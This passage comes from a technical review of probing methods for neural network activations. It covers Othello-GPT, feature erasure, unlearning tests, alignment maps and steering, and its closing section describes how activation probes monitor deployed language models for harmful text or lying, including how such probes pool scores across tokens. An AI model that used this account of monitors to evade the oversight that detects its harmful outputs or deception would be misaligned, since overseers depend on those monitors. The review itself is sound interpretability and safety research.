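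The later toy experiments in *Compressed Computation* strengthen the case for by-products. A network with 100 yes-or-no inputs, three active at a time, and 1,000 hidden units learned to make the AND of every pair of inputs linearly readable. There are 4,950 pairs, too many for each to have its own unit. Instead, every unit weighted each input by either about 0.1 or about −0.25, with no visible pattern.

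For any two inputs, the units therefore fall into four groups. Group A has the positive weight on both inputs, B₁ and B₂ have it on only one of them, and C has the negative weight on both. With a small constant of 0.05 added, and ignoring the other inputs, the typical outputs are:

| First input | Second input | A | B₁ | B₂ | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
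| 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A linear probe can read AND as 4(A + C − B₁ − B₂) and XOR, which the network never had to compute, as (20/3)(B₁ + B₂ − 2C). When the first layer's weights were frozen at random values, a trained readout used the units in much the same way. The paper concludes that if few features are active at once and their directions are random enough, a linear probe can read any yes-or-no function of them, with some error.

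That conclusion seems to conflict with the result from the shuffled LLaMA, where the XOR was unreadable. Noise may explain the difference. By the paper's estimate, the variance of the error grows with the square of the number of active inputs and is inversely proportional to the number of hidden units. With about ten or more active inputs, training began to settle on cruder solutions. A language model's activations probably hold many more active features than that, and Marks had only about 2,400 statements to train each probe on. The XOR may therefore have been present in the shuffled network but too faint for the probe to find. In a separate simulation with random layers, XORs became readable only when the input contained many copies of each feature, and trained language models may have such redundancy.

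Penalised probes tend to prefer a plain input to an XOR in this network, but this depends on the type of penalty. Penalising the sum of the weights' absolute values instead of their squares can reverse the preference for some proportions of positive and negative weights.

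## Tests where the right answer is known

Researchers can check a probe's result when they control the task, delete a feature themselves or have an independent record of the truth. They can't do this for XORs of features in a language model, because nobody knows which ones the model should contain. A false positive occurs when researchers wrongly credit a probe's success to the network, and a false negative occurs when a probe misses something the network contains.

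### Othello-GPT

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each new disc must trap some of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs change colour. Othello-GPT learned from the move lists of 20 million random games and was never given the board or the rules. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal 93% of the time before training and 0.01% of the time after.

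The moves determine the board, so Li and colleagues knew the true state of every square after every move. They trained probes to label each square black, white or empty. The best linear probe was wrong 20.4% of the time, and the best MLP with one hidden layer was wrong 1.7% of the time. They concluded that Othello-GPT represents the board nonlinearly. An MLP could also compute the board from traces of the moves, and a copy of the network with random weights helps check for this. On that copy, the same kind of MLP was wrong at least 25.4% of the time, hardly better than a linear probe, so most of its success on the trained network came from something that training added.

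Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same network with the labels "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move. These are the lowest error rates at any layer in the two papers:

| Network | Probe | Labels | 2022 paper (%) | 2023 paper (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Linear | Black, white, empty | 20.4 | 25.0 |
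| Trained | MLP | Black, white, empty | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Trained | Linear | Mine, yours, empty | – | 0.4 |
| Random weights | Linear | Black, white, empty | 26.7 | – |
| Random weights | MLP | Black, white, empty | 25.4 | – |

With the new labels, a linear probe beat the MLP. Recall that a disc's colour is the XOR of its ownership and whose turn it is. Let t be 1 when black is about to move, m be 1 when a disc is mine, and w be 1 when the disc is white. Then w = m XOR t:

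| t | m | w |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

A linear probe can read from Othello-GPT's activations whether the disc on each square belongs to the player to move (m), but it can't combine this with whose turn it is (t) to get the disc's colour. An MLP can do so with two hidden units per square. A linear probe trained only on positions with black to move would have looked almost perfect, because colour and ownership coincide in those positions. With white to move, it would have got nearly every disc wrong.

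The relation also works in reverse, since m = w XOR t. If Othello-GPT had stored colour linearly, reading "mine" would have required an MLP probe. The capacity a probe needs therefore depends on how well the researcher's label matches the network's own variables, and neither label is simpler in itself. Nanda and colleagues warn of "projecting our preconceptions". In their example, a network that calculates gravity might store the square of a distance, which is what the formula uses. A linear probe would then read the squared distance perfectly but the distance itself only roughly. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, show that whole circuits can also be described with different variables. They replace one variable in a circuit of logic gates with a new one that records whether the original matches another variable, and the new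 circuit translates exactly into the old.

Some evidence beyond the probes suggests that "mine" and "yours" are Othello-GPT's own variables. Nanda and colleagues found attention heads that attend only to the current player's earlier moves, and others that attend only to the opponent's.

The linear probe's failure on black and white wrongly suggested that the board is not linearly accessible, but correctly indicated that colour is not. The probe's 75% to 80% accuracy on colour was misleading too. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) applied conditional probing to Othello-GPT, with a baseline that recorded where players had placed discs but ignored later captures. Adding the network's activations to this baseline lowered a linear probe's accuracy by 0.1 points for black and white and raised it by 18 points for mine and theirs. So the linear probe could get its score on colour from the placements alone,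 and that score is no evidence that the network keeps track of captures.

Later work has mostly confirmed the linear interpretation. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that the relabelled linear probe succeeds even on a single-layer Othello-GPT. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on the game and recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy using an unsupervised method, which doesn't require choosing labels. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) notes that using a separate probe for each square ignores the fact that the square and the owner of its disc are distinct concepts. If the network stores them in a shared format, 64 independent probes overstate the capacity needed to read the board.

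### Features that researchers removed

A researcher can also delete a feature from the activations and check whether a probe still finds it. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) did this to look for a second copy of the board in the network. For each square, the study removed the two directions a linear probe used, then trained a new linear probe. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, the score of a random guess among three labels. Always guessing "empty" was right 53% of the time in the 2022 data, so the 33% may partly reflect how the new probe was trained or scored. The paper concludes that the representation of the board is unique, but the test supports only the narrower claim that there is no second linear copy, because a linear probe would miss a nonlinear copy that survived the removal.

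That is what happened in the study of networks that model atoms. After *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* had removed chemical composition with a linear formula, boosted trees could still recover average atomic mass, while ridge regression (a linear probe with a weight penalty) scored about zero. The linear result was bound to happen. Write X for the activations and Z for the composition, which consists of the fraction of atoms of each element and the total number of atoms. The method keeps only the residual

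X − Zβ

and picks β by least squares, which makes every number in the residual uncorrelated with every number in Z. The average mass is itself a weighted sum of the fractions,

12f_C + 1f_H + 14f_N + 16f_O + 19f_F

so it is uncorrelated with the residual as well. A linear probe has nothing to work with, whatever the network stored. Its score of zero confirms that the subtraction worked as designed, but it can't show that composition is gone.

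Subtracting the best linear prediction from an activation can still leave a feature fully recoverable. For example, suppose that molecules contain 0, 1 or 3 fluorine atoms, equally often, and that one activation is the square of this count, so it is 0, 1 or 9. The best linear prediction of the activation from the count c is (22c − 6)/7, and subtracting it leaves residuals of 6/7, −9/7 and 3/7. These are uncorrelated with the count, so a linear probe scores zero. But each count has a different residual, so a decision tree with two cut-offs recovers the count exactly.

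The tree has to learn from its labels that −9/7 means one atom, but it can learn this only because the residual still differs among the three counts. So although the paper calls the trees' scores inflated, they correctly showed that composition was still present. They would mislead only a researcher who assumed that composition was gone and attributed the scores to something else.

The paper itself seems to make that mistake with one network, ANI-2x. The target was the HOMO–LUMO gap, an energy difference between two electron states that depends on a molecule's shape as well as its composition. On the residual, ridge regression had an R² of 0.331 and an MLP 0.784. The paper attributes the difference to geometric information that ANI-2x stores nonlinearly. But a linear formula based on composition alone explains 0.389 of the variance in the gap. A prediction uncorrelated with composition can't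 explain that share, so its R² can be at most 0.611. The MLP exceeded this limit by 0.173, so at least that much of its score came from composition, as the trees' scores did.

A better test in the same paper compares isomers, which are molecules with the same atoms in different arrangements. A linear classifier predicted which of two isomers has the larger gap. It was right for 66.5% to 94.6% of pairs, depending on the network, and for 52.5% when it received only the part of the activations that composition predicts. Because isomers have the same composition, even a very powerful probe could not use composition to choose between them. When the probe is nonlinear, matching examples on the unwanted feature is therefore safer than subtracting it.

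### A class the network never saw

Machine unlearning is meant to make a trained network behave as if it had never seen certain data, for instance after a patient withdraws consent. The correct result is known in principle, because researchers can retrain the network from scratch without the data. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision Models Truly Forget?*, used retrained networks to judge several unlearning methods. For each network, they trained a linear probe to tell examples of the forgotten class from the rest.

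On a set of chest X-rays, a method called boundary unlearning stopped the network from ever giving the forgotten diagnosis, but the probe still identified the forgotten class with 94.7% accuracy. This score alone does not prove that the network retained information about the class, because the probe scored 79.2% on the network retrained without it. Across six datasets, probes on retrained networks scored between 54% and 83%. Features that a network learns from other classes can also separate a class it was not trained on.

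The retrained network's score is therefore the baseline, and only the 15 points above it count as a trace of the forgotten data. Chance, about 50%, would be too low a baseline and would produce false positives. An untrained network's score would often be too low as well, because that network lacks the general visual features learned from the remaining classes. On MNIST's handwritten digits, probes on the retrained network scored 99.4%, which leaves almost no room above the baseline, so the test can't detect a trace.

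Yu and colleagues describe the linear probe as a conservative estimate, since a nonlinear one might recover more. For the forgetting gap this doesn't follow, because a stronger probe can raise the baseline too. Their own comparison with an MLP probe gives these accuracies:

| Dataset | Linear: retrained | Linear: unlearned | Gap | MLP: retrained | MLP: unlearned | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
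| CIFAR-10 | 83.3 | 88.1 | 4.8 | 86.7 | 87.1 | 0.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.3 | 79.4 | 5.1 | 71.6 | 78.8 | 7.2 |
| Brain scans | 79.6 | 88.9 | 9.3 | 80.4 | 86.9 | 6.5 |
| Chest X-rays | 78.0 | 94.6 | 16.6 | 80.8 | 92.6 | 11.8 |
| ModelNet | 71.6 | 79.2 | 7.6 | 65.1 | 76.0 | 10.9 |
| Yahoo Answers | 53.6 | 60.7 | 7.1 | 54.8 | 61.0 | 6.2 |

The gap shrank on four of the six datasets and nearly vanished on CIFAR-10. On five of the six, the MLP was less accurate than the linear probe on the unlearned network, although an MLP can in principle reproduce any linear probe. The MLP had more capacity than it could use well with the available data.

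Low probe scores also need careful interpretation. One unlearning method lowered the probe's score on the X-rays to 9.4 points below the retrained baseline, but the network's accuracy on the classes it was supposed to keep had fallen to 34%. The method had damaged the activations in general, so the low score wasn't evidence of selective forgetting. When the data to forget were a random 5% or 10% of the examples instead of a whole class, probes scored about 50% on every network, including those whose activations had barely changed since they were trained on those examples. A score at chance therefore doesn't show that a network has forgotten them.

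### When a stronger probe does not help

In these tests, giving a probe more capacity often turned a failure into a success, whether or not success was the right result. Yao, Polesello and colleagues (2026), in *The Perception-Physics Paradox*, report a case where it did not. They matched infrared satellite images of tropical cyclones from 1980 to 2024 with weather agencies' records of the air pressure at each storm's centre, which is lower in stronger storms. They then trained probes to predict the pressure from the activations of general-purpose image models. A probe that always predicted the average pressure would have an error of 1.

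Linear probes did worse on intense storms, with a pressure below 980 hectopascals, than on moderate ones. To check whether the probes were too weak, Yao and colleagues tried larger ones on DINOv3, the model with the best linear results:

| Probe | Error, moderate storms | Error, intense storms |
|---|---|---|
| MLP | 0.382 | 0.473 |
| Small transformer | 0.284 | 0.503 |

The transformer's error on moderate storms was a quarter lower than the MLP's, but on intense storms it was slightly higher. If DINOv3 had stored the pressure of intense storms in a complicated form, the larger probe should have helped there as well.

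Yao and colleagues also trained an ordinary image network on the pixels to check whether the images reveal the pressure of an intense storm. Its error on intense storms was about 0.4, so DINOv3 seems to discard some of what the images show. DINOv3's activations for intense storms vary in about 60% fewer effective directions, so storms with different pressures end up close together. This makes a true negative plausible, but showing even that required both a stronger probe and a network trained on the raw input.

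The margin between 0.4 and 0.473 is modest, however, and the result does not hold for every pretrained model. V-JEPA2, which was trained on video and received short clips instead of single images, reached 0.334 on intense storms with only a linear probe. It still did better on moderate storms (0.235), so part of the difference between the two groups is probably because the task is harder for intense storms. The right answers are also less certain here than in Othello, because direct measurements over the ocean are rare and meteorologists commonly estimate a storm's pressure from infrared images.

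### New combinations of familiar features

The probes so far were tested on data much like their training data. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) instead tested probes on combinations of active features that were left out of the training data. They generated artificial activations as weighted sums of more features than there were dimensions, so they knew every feature's value and direction. The probe had to predict whether one feature's value was above one half.

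Three on-or-off features in two dimensions are enough to produce a failure. Let their directions be (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), and let exactly two be active at a time. The probe looks for feature 1 and trains only on the first two rows:

| Active features | Activations (x, y) | Feature 1 active? | Probe score, 2x + y − ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | (1, 1) | Yes | 2.5 |
| 2 and 3 | (−1, 0) | No | −2.5 |
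| 1 and 3 (new) | (0, −1) | Yes | −1.5 |

The score in the last column comes from the straight boundary with the widest margin between the two training cases. This boundary classifies both training cases correctly but gets the new one wrong. In training, feature 1 was active exactly when feature 3 was not, and the probe learned to use both features.

A decoder that uses the three directions can do better by finding the smallest non-negative feature values that, multiplied by their directions, add up to the activations. For (0, −1), these values are 1, 0 and 1, which is correct even though the decoder has never been given that combination.

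In the experiments, linear probes were right on 83% of new combinations. A sparse decoder given the true directions reached about 97% at every size tested, up to 10,000 features. A sparse decoder that had to learn the directions from the activations reached 92% with up to 500 features. With many more features, it learned the directions poorly and did worse than the linear probe, so a richer decoder helped only when its directions were accurate.

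Barin-Pacela and colleagues attribute the linear probes' failure to superposition, which can turn a flat boundary between feature values into a curved one between activations. The small example suggests that gaps in the training data are a second cause. The linear score x + ½ classifies all three combinations in that example correctly, and the probe missed it only because the training data left one out. An MLP trained on the same two combinations would have no label for the third either. The 83% figure doesn't show how much each cause contributes, but training a linear probe on every combination would show how much of the shortfall remains once the data has no gaps.

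The paper also estimates that a linear decoder would need about 20,000 dimensions to read a million features with 100 active at once, far more than the 4,096 of a typical language model. This estimate uses the worst-case bound and assumes its unknown constant is one. Vompa's result for typical combinations requires many fewer dimensions.

The difference was slight on real language models. Over eight text classification tasks, the sparse decoder with learned directions averaged 95.79% on Gemma-2-2B and the linear probe averaged 95.62%. On the smallest Pythia model, they averaged 92.38% and 92.21%. These tasks included only combinations of concepts seen in training. Barin-Pacela and colleagues could not test whether linear probes on language models fail in the same way because, they say, no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts in ordinary text. Marks trained a truth probe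 on statements without "not", and it transferred badly to negated statements, which suggests that some do.

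## Interventions: does the network use what the probe finds?

A probe's score depends only on a layer's activations and the labels. Randomizing every weight after that layer would leave the score unchanged, even though the network could no longer do anything sensible with the feature. A probe therefore can't show that a network uses a feature, whatever the probe's capacity. To test that, researchers also change the activations and observe the output.

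Researchers test whether a network uses a feature in three main ways. They can erase the feature and see whether the network gets worse at its task. They can replace the feature's value with its value on another input and see whether the output changes to match. Or they can add a direction to the activations, which is called steering, and see whether the output moves as predicted. For erasing and replacing, they usually find the feature with a trained decoder, so the decoder's capacity matters here too.

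### Features that the task does not need

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, using data in which a chosen feature could not help. In one experiment the feature was tense, and they kept only training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. They then trained MLP probes to tell past from present. With chance at 50%, the probe on one LSTM scored 78.4%, compared with 80.4% when the same LSTM was trained on an equally large sample of mixed tenses.

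Much of this information came from the networks' pretrained word vectors. In a network that only added up its word vectors, probe accuracy for tense fell from 83.7% to 60.1% when those vectors started out random. A probe can therefore find a feature because it was already in the pretrained vectors, whether or not the task requires it.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested more directly whether BERT uses a feature by erasing it from the last layer. Using a procedure called iterative nullspace projection, they trained a linear probe for the feature, removed the directions it used, and repeated this with new probes until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common label. They then passed the edited activations to the part of BERT that predicts words. Because removing any directions can do damage, they also removed the same number of random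 directions as a control. Before any removal, BERT's word predictions were 94% accurate.

| Feature | Probe accuracy (%) | Most common label (%) | Directions removed, of 768 | Word accuracy, feature erased (%) | Word accuracy, random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
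| Named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes could detect where phrases start and end, but erasing this information did not hurt BERT's predictions. Erasing part-of-speech information hurt them badly, much more than random removal did. The result for grammatical relations is weak evidence, because the erasure removed nearly the whole layer and random removal was almost as harmful.

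In these tests BERT could see the word it was predicting. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's training, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3%. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries slightly at its last layer, and it may use them more in earlier layers.

### Why removing one direction is not enough

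A cheaper and more common test removes only the direction that a single probe has found. If w is that direction, scaled to length 1, the edited activations are

h′ = h − ⟨w, h⟩w

Researchers often take a large drop in accuracy to mean that the network needs the feature, and no drop to mean that it doesn't. *Refit the Probe* objects that both conclusions assume the feature is gone from h′, which is easy to check by training a new probe on h′.

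The paper's example is a layer that stores a yes-or-no feature y twice, as (y, y). Suppose the probe reads the first copy. Removing the probe's direction leaves (0, y), so the feature is still in the layer, and a new probe can read it perfectly from the second copy. The network's accuracy collapses if it uses the first copy and doesn't change if it uses the second.

A feature can remain recoverable after a probe's direction w is removed, even if the activations contain no exact copy of it elsewhere. If the average activations for "yes" and "no" differ by a vector δ, then removing the unit vector w leaves a difference of δ − ⟨w, δ⟩w, which is zero only if w points exactly along δ. A trained probe rarely finds exactly that direction, because it also adjusts to the noise in the activations.

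The experiments used small networks that tracked the parity of a string of bits, the running product of permutations, or the nesting depth of brackets. After one direction was removed, a new probe scored within 0.02 of the original in 58 of 60 runs. Removing that direction lowered the networks' accuracy above chance by at most 4.9% on parity and permutations. Iterative nullspace projection lowered it by between 78% and 98% in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, while removing random directions lowered it by at most 3.9%.

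*Refit the Probe* concludes that the networks depend on the readable feature after all. That is right, but the size of the effect is not surprising, because the feature was the answer the network had to give, and in eight of the ten combinations the erased layer was the last of four. A network can hardly output the correct parity of a string after losing nearly every linear trace of it in the last layer.

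The erasure was also often incomplete. In the LSTMs that tracked parity, new probes still averaged 85.9% after the procedure removed 100 of the layer's 128 directions. By contrast, in one run with Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, removing 23 directions left a new probe at chance, but the network solved the task as well as before. It must have used something that a linear probe could not read. Similarly, nonlinear traces of chemical composition survived linear subtraction in the networks that model atoms.

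### Swapping values through an alignment map

Erasure tests whether a network needs a feature. Swapping tests the more specific claim that the feature plays a particular part in a computation. Suppose a network sees four objects and has to say whether the first pair and the second pair are alike in being matched or unmatched. A researcher might guess that it follows this algorithm:

v₁ = (x₁ equals x₂)

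v₂ = (x₃ equals x₄)

answer = (v₁ equals v₂)

To test whether the network computes v₁, the researcher runs it on two inputs. The base is A A B C, where v₁ is true, v₂ is false and the answer is no. The source is D E F F, where v₁ is false. Putting the source's v₁ into the base makes both variables false, so the algorithm's answer changes to yes. If the network computes v₁, copying the matching part of its activations from the source run into the base run should also change its answer to yes.

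The matching part is rarely a tidy set of neurons, so researchers look for it with an alignment map. This is an invertible function φ that turns the activations into a new list of the same length. Some entries of the new list, z, stand for v₁, and the remaining entries, u, hold everything else. The swap takes z from the source and u from the base, then converts back:

h_new = φ⁻¹(z_source, u_base)

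Researchers train φ so that the network's answers after such swaps agree with the algorithm's. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of held-out swaps on which the two answers agree. Most studies restrict φ to rotations because they assume that networks store variables linearly. Geiger and colleagues report that a rotation was enough to find this algorithm in a small network trained on the task.

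### Any network, any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a restriction the test becomes empty. For any algorithm and any network, some alignment map gives perfect agreement, provided that:

- the possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are;
- no two inputs produce the same activations at any layer;
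- at every layer, some activations lead to each possible output;
- the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps;
- the network solves the task.

The second assumption is realistic for language models, given the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues that different prompts produce different activations.

Such a map exists because every input has its own activations. This lets φ work as a lookup table that gives each input the right value of v₁ as z and a unique label as u. After a swap, z and u may form a combination that no real input produces. The map can then convert that combination into any unused activations, including ones that lead to the answer the algorithm requires, so that φ computes the answer instead of the network.

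The proof doesn't show that training can find such a map, so Sutter and colleagues tried to train one. They used a three-layer network on the task with two pairs of objects. With rotations, agreement was much lower at the third layer than at the earlier ones, which would normally suggest that the variables are no longer there. With a flexible nonlinear map, agreement was nearly perfect at every layer, and it also exceeded 80% on an untrained network with random weights.

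They repeated this on Pythia language models with sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm had one inner variable, recording whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the two larger models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned the task. Nonlinear maps still reached 100% agreement on randomly weighted models of every size. These models violate the theorem's last assumption, so the problem also occurs where the theorem does not apply.

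Alignment maps have the same capacity problem as probes. A probe learns from labels, and an alignment map learns from the algorithm's answers, so either can compute the variable itself instead of reading it from the network. Sutter and colleagues call the result the nonlinear representation dilemma. Researchers may miss variables that a network stores nonlinearly if they allow only linear maps, but they can find any variable they look for if they allow any map.

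### Two replies

One reply is to require the map to work on new kinds of input. A lookup table has no entry for a name that wasn't in its training data. When Sutter and colleagues trained and tested the map on different names, agreement was low. Ordinary held-out sentences had not exposed the problem because they reused the training names.

Geiger and colleagues base their answer on this point. They accept that, in a minimal sense, a network implements every algorithm that some map can align with it. But they argue that a useful explanation should predict the network's behavior on unfamiliar inputs, and a contrived map will not help with that. They overstate the difficulty when they call the necessary maps too hard to learn even with many-layered reversible networks. Sutter and colleagues found this for only one of the three algorithms they tested on pairs of objects, and the maps for the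 other two trained well.

The other reply is to report how complex a map has to be, as accuracy–complexity curves do for probes. For the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, a map with eight layers gave near-perfect agreement throughout training, even before the model could do the task. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only later, and linear maps came close only at the end, so the complexity needed for a perfect score fell as the model learned. The linear maps followed the model's own accuracy most closely, but Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot formally explain why this should favour a linear account. Linear maps also sometimes scored above the model's own accuracy, so they too may have learned part of the task.

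### Linear maps can mislead too

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) showed in *Parasite Features* that a linear map can also produce a variable that the network does not have. They started from a made-up rule for English in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones.

A small example shows how a swap can seem to confirm this rule. Let one activation, d, be −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and suppose that later layers ignore it. Let another activation, s, control the verb, which is singular when s is negative and plural when s is positive. Both subjects are singular, so s is −1 for both. Now choose the linear map

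z = d, u = s − d

For "man", z is −1 and u is 0. For "woman", z is 1 and u is −2. Swapping z from "woman" into the "man" sentence gives z = 1 and u = 0. Converting back gives d = 1 and s = u + d = 1, so the verb becomes plural. The reverse swap gives s = −3, so the verb stays singular. In both swaps the verb follows the swapped gender, although the network never uses gender to choose the verb. This happens because the map ties d, which only distinguishes the inputs, to s, an unrelated direction that controls the output.

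*Parasite Features* proves that an invertible linear map of this kind exists whenever the inputs separate cleanly enough along the first direction and the second direction controls the output. In the experiments, a rotation followed by a linear map on just two coordinates was enough to produce the false rule in a one-billion-parameter Pythia model.

The same method appeared to find something much more plausible in Llama 3.1 8B, a variable that records whether to carry the one in two-digit addition. Rotations alone had failed to find it. But when the researchers deleted the two dimensions that the map used, Llama's accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This shows that Llama can add without those two dimensions, but by the argument of *Refit the Probe*, information about the carry may remain elsewhere in the layer.

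The shape of the two-dimensional space is better evidence. Moving activations along one diagonal changed the sum by ten, but ordinary problems with and without a carry differed along the other diagonal, and all of them lay in the region where the output did not change. For genuine subject-verb agreement, by contrast, singular sentences already lay in the region that produces singular verbs, and plural sentences in the region that produces plural verbs.

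Critics may still ask when such a map counts as false. Makelov and colleagues described a similar illusion in 2024, in which an intervention uses a direction that later layers ignore. As *Parasite Features* recounts, Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine representation can overlap with such directions, so using one is not by itself a fault. *Parasite Features* therefore judges a map instead by whether the two directions are at all related in the network's normal operation, though it concedes that this is hard to define.

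### Steering without a readable answer

If a feature can be readable but unused, interventions might also work where a decoder finds nothing. *Steerable but Not Decodable* looked for such cases with function vectors. A function vector is the average of a model's activations on prompts that contain worked examples of a task, minus the average on prompts without examples. Adding a vector for "name the capital" should make the model name capitals without examples in the prompt.

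The study tested the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B on 12 tasks. It compared steering with the logit lens, which applies the model's own final readout to the activations of an earlier layer. The lens has no weights to train, so it cannot learn the task. The study counted a task as readable if the right token was among the lens's top ten at least 10% of the time at some layer, and as steerable if steering worked at least 10% of the time.

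Of the 72 combinations of task and model, 58 were both readable and steerable, three were only readable, and ten were only steerable. In the base version of Llama, which had one of the largest gaps, steering made the model name the right capital 88% of the time, but the lens found it at most 5.6% of the time.

This contrast is weaker than it sounds. The lens was applied to the model without the function vector, and its best reading came from the last layer, where the lens simply gives the model's own prediction. The unsteered model was therefore seldom about to name the capital. The scoring also differed, because steering succeeded if the answer appeared anywhere in the next five tokens, while the lens was scored on one particular token. Even after steering, the lens's reading for capitals never rose above 7.8%. These results fit the paper's interpretation that a function vector specifies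 which task to do and does not contain the answer.

A stronger decoder could still show whether the answer was present in another form. A tuned lens, which rescales and shifts each activation before decoding it, recovered the answer in only one of the steerable cases, which the paper counts as 14 for this check instead of ten. The study then trained an MLP probe for each task and layer, and a control probe on shuffled answers. A case counted as a success only if the MLP probe beat the control by at least five points, which it did in five of the ten cases. The clearest was naming a word's first letter with the chat version of Gemma, where the MLP probe scored 91.2%, the control 34.6% and the logit lens 8.1%.

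The control mattered most for a task about the colours of objects. The MLP's top ten included the right colour 82% to 88% of the time on all six models, but the control scored 88% to 99%. There are so few common colours that a probe can list ten of them and usually be right without using any information about the object. Three of the ten steerable cases involved this task, so without the control the MLP would have seemed to read at least eight of the ten.

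The study classifies the five remaining cases as features that none of its decoders could recover. In the three colour cases, the control scored so close to the maximum that no probe could have clearly beaten it. Scoring only the probe's first choice would be more informative. In the other two cases, synonyms in Mistral and first letters in Llama, each probe was trained on fewer than a hundred distinct words, and a test word's synonym may never have appeared among the training answers. These failures are therefore also weak evidence that the features can't be recovered.

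The five successes don't prove nonlinear storage either. The logit lens has fixed weights, and the tuned lens can only adjust each activation separately. An ordinary linear probe, whose weights are trained without these constraints, might have recovered the same answers.

### Do language models use nonlinear variables?

If language models linearly store every variable they use, researchers can use only linear maps and avoid half of the dilemma. Geiger and colleagues state that nobody has yet found a variable that a pretrained large language model both uses and stores nonlinearly. But the survey by Lee and colleagues, which describes some of the same evidence, lists several findings as counterexamples to the claim that networks represent every feature as a direction.

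The best-known case is the days of the week, which GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange in a circle. No single direction holds the day, so the survey counts it as nonlinear. But the circle lies in a flat plane. If the activations for a day at angle θ are (cos θ, sin θ), a linear probe can give day k the weights (cos θₖ, sin θₖ), and its score is

cos θₖ cos θ + sin θₖ sin θ = cos(θ − θₖ)

which is highest for the right day. A rotation can also isolate the plane and swap both of its coordinates at once. Geiger and colleagues therefore call such features linear but multidimensional.

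Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols are a less ambiguous example of networks that use a nonlinear code, though they are not pretrained language models. They store a symbol's identity as a direction and its position in the sequence as a distance along that direction. Suppose that the symbol A adds 1 to the total along its direction if it comes first and 0.1 if it comes second. The total is 0.1 or 1.1 when A is second and 0 or 1 when it is not, so no single threshold can separate the two cases.

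Recent steering experiments give more reason to take curved representations seriously. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) fitted curved surfaces to models' activations and steered along them. This changed the models' outputs in a natural way, while steering in a straight line took the activations off the surface and produced unnatural outputs. On a circle of months, for example, a straight path from January to July passes through the centre, where the linear probe above would score every month equally.

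*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) found a similar distortion in a language model's predictions of numbers. The researchers tried to move the average of a predicted bell curve from 300 to 500 while keeping its width. Steering in a straight line made the curve much too wide by the time its average reached 500, but steering along the curved path kept its shape.

Both results show that one fixed direction can be a poor way to change a variable. A linear alignment map might still work, because a curved path can lie inside a flat subspace of a few dimensions, and a swap can replace all of those dimensions. A convincing counterexample to Geiger and colleagues' statement would be a variable in a pretrained model that a nonlinear map can swap but a linear map of any reasonable size cannot. The nonlinear map would also have to work on unfamiliar inputs and fail on the same model with random weights.

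## Evidence from probes used as monitors

AI companies also use probes to monitor deployed language models. The probe reads the activations as the model processes a conversation, and raises an alarm if the text looks harmful or the model seems to be lying. This takes little extra compute because the model has already computed the activations. The probe needs to catch harmful text unlike its training examples and seldom flag harmless text. Extra capacity is therefore useful if it improves predictions on new inputs, even if the probe then computes part of the feature itself.

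Monitoring results show how well a limited decoder can recover a label when the inputs change, which is a demanding test of accessibility. A good monitor may combine many simpler clues, so its success doesn't establish how the network encodes the feature or whether the network has a single variable for it.

### Pooling is a form of capacity

A monitor has to give one score to a text of many tokens, and pooling is the step that combines them. Write hⱼ for the activations at token j of n. A mean-pooled linear probe averages the tokens' scores:

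(1/n) Σ ⟨w, hⱼ⟩

A max-pooled one takes the highest score, maxⱼ ⟨w, hⱼ⟩. An attention probe learns a second list of weights, q, which sets how much each token counts:

Σ exp(⟨q, hⱼ⟩)⟨v, hⱼ⟩ / Σ exp(⟨q, hⱼ⟩)

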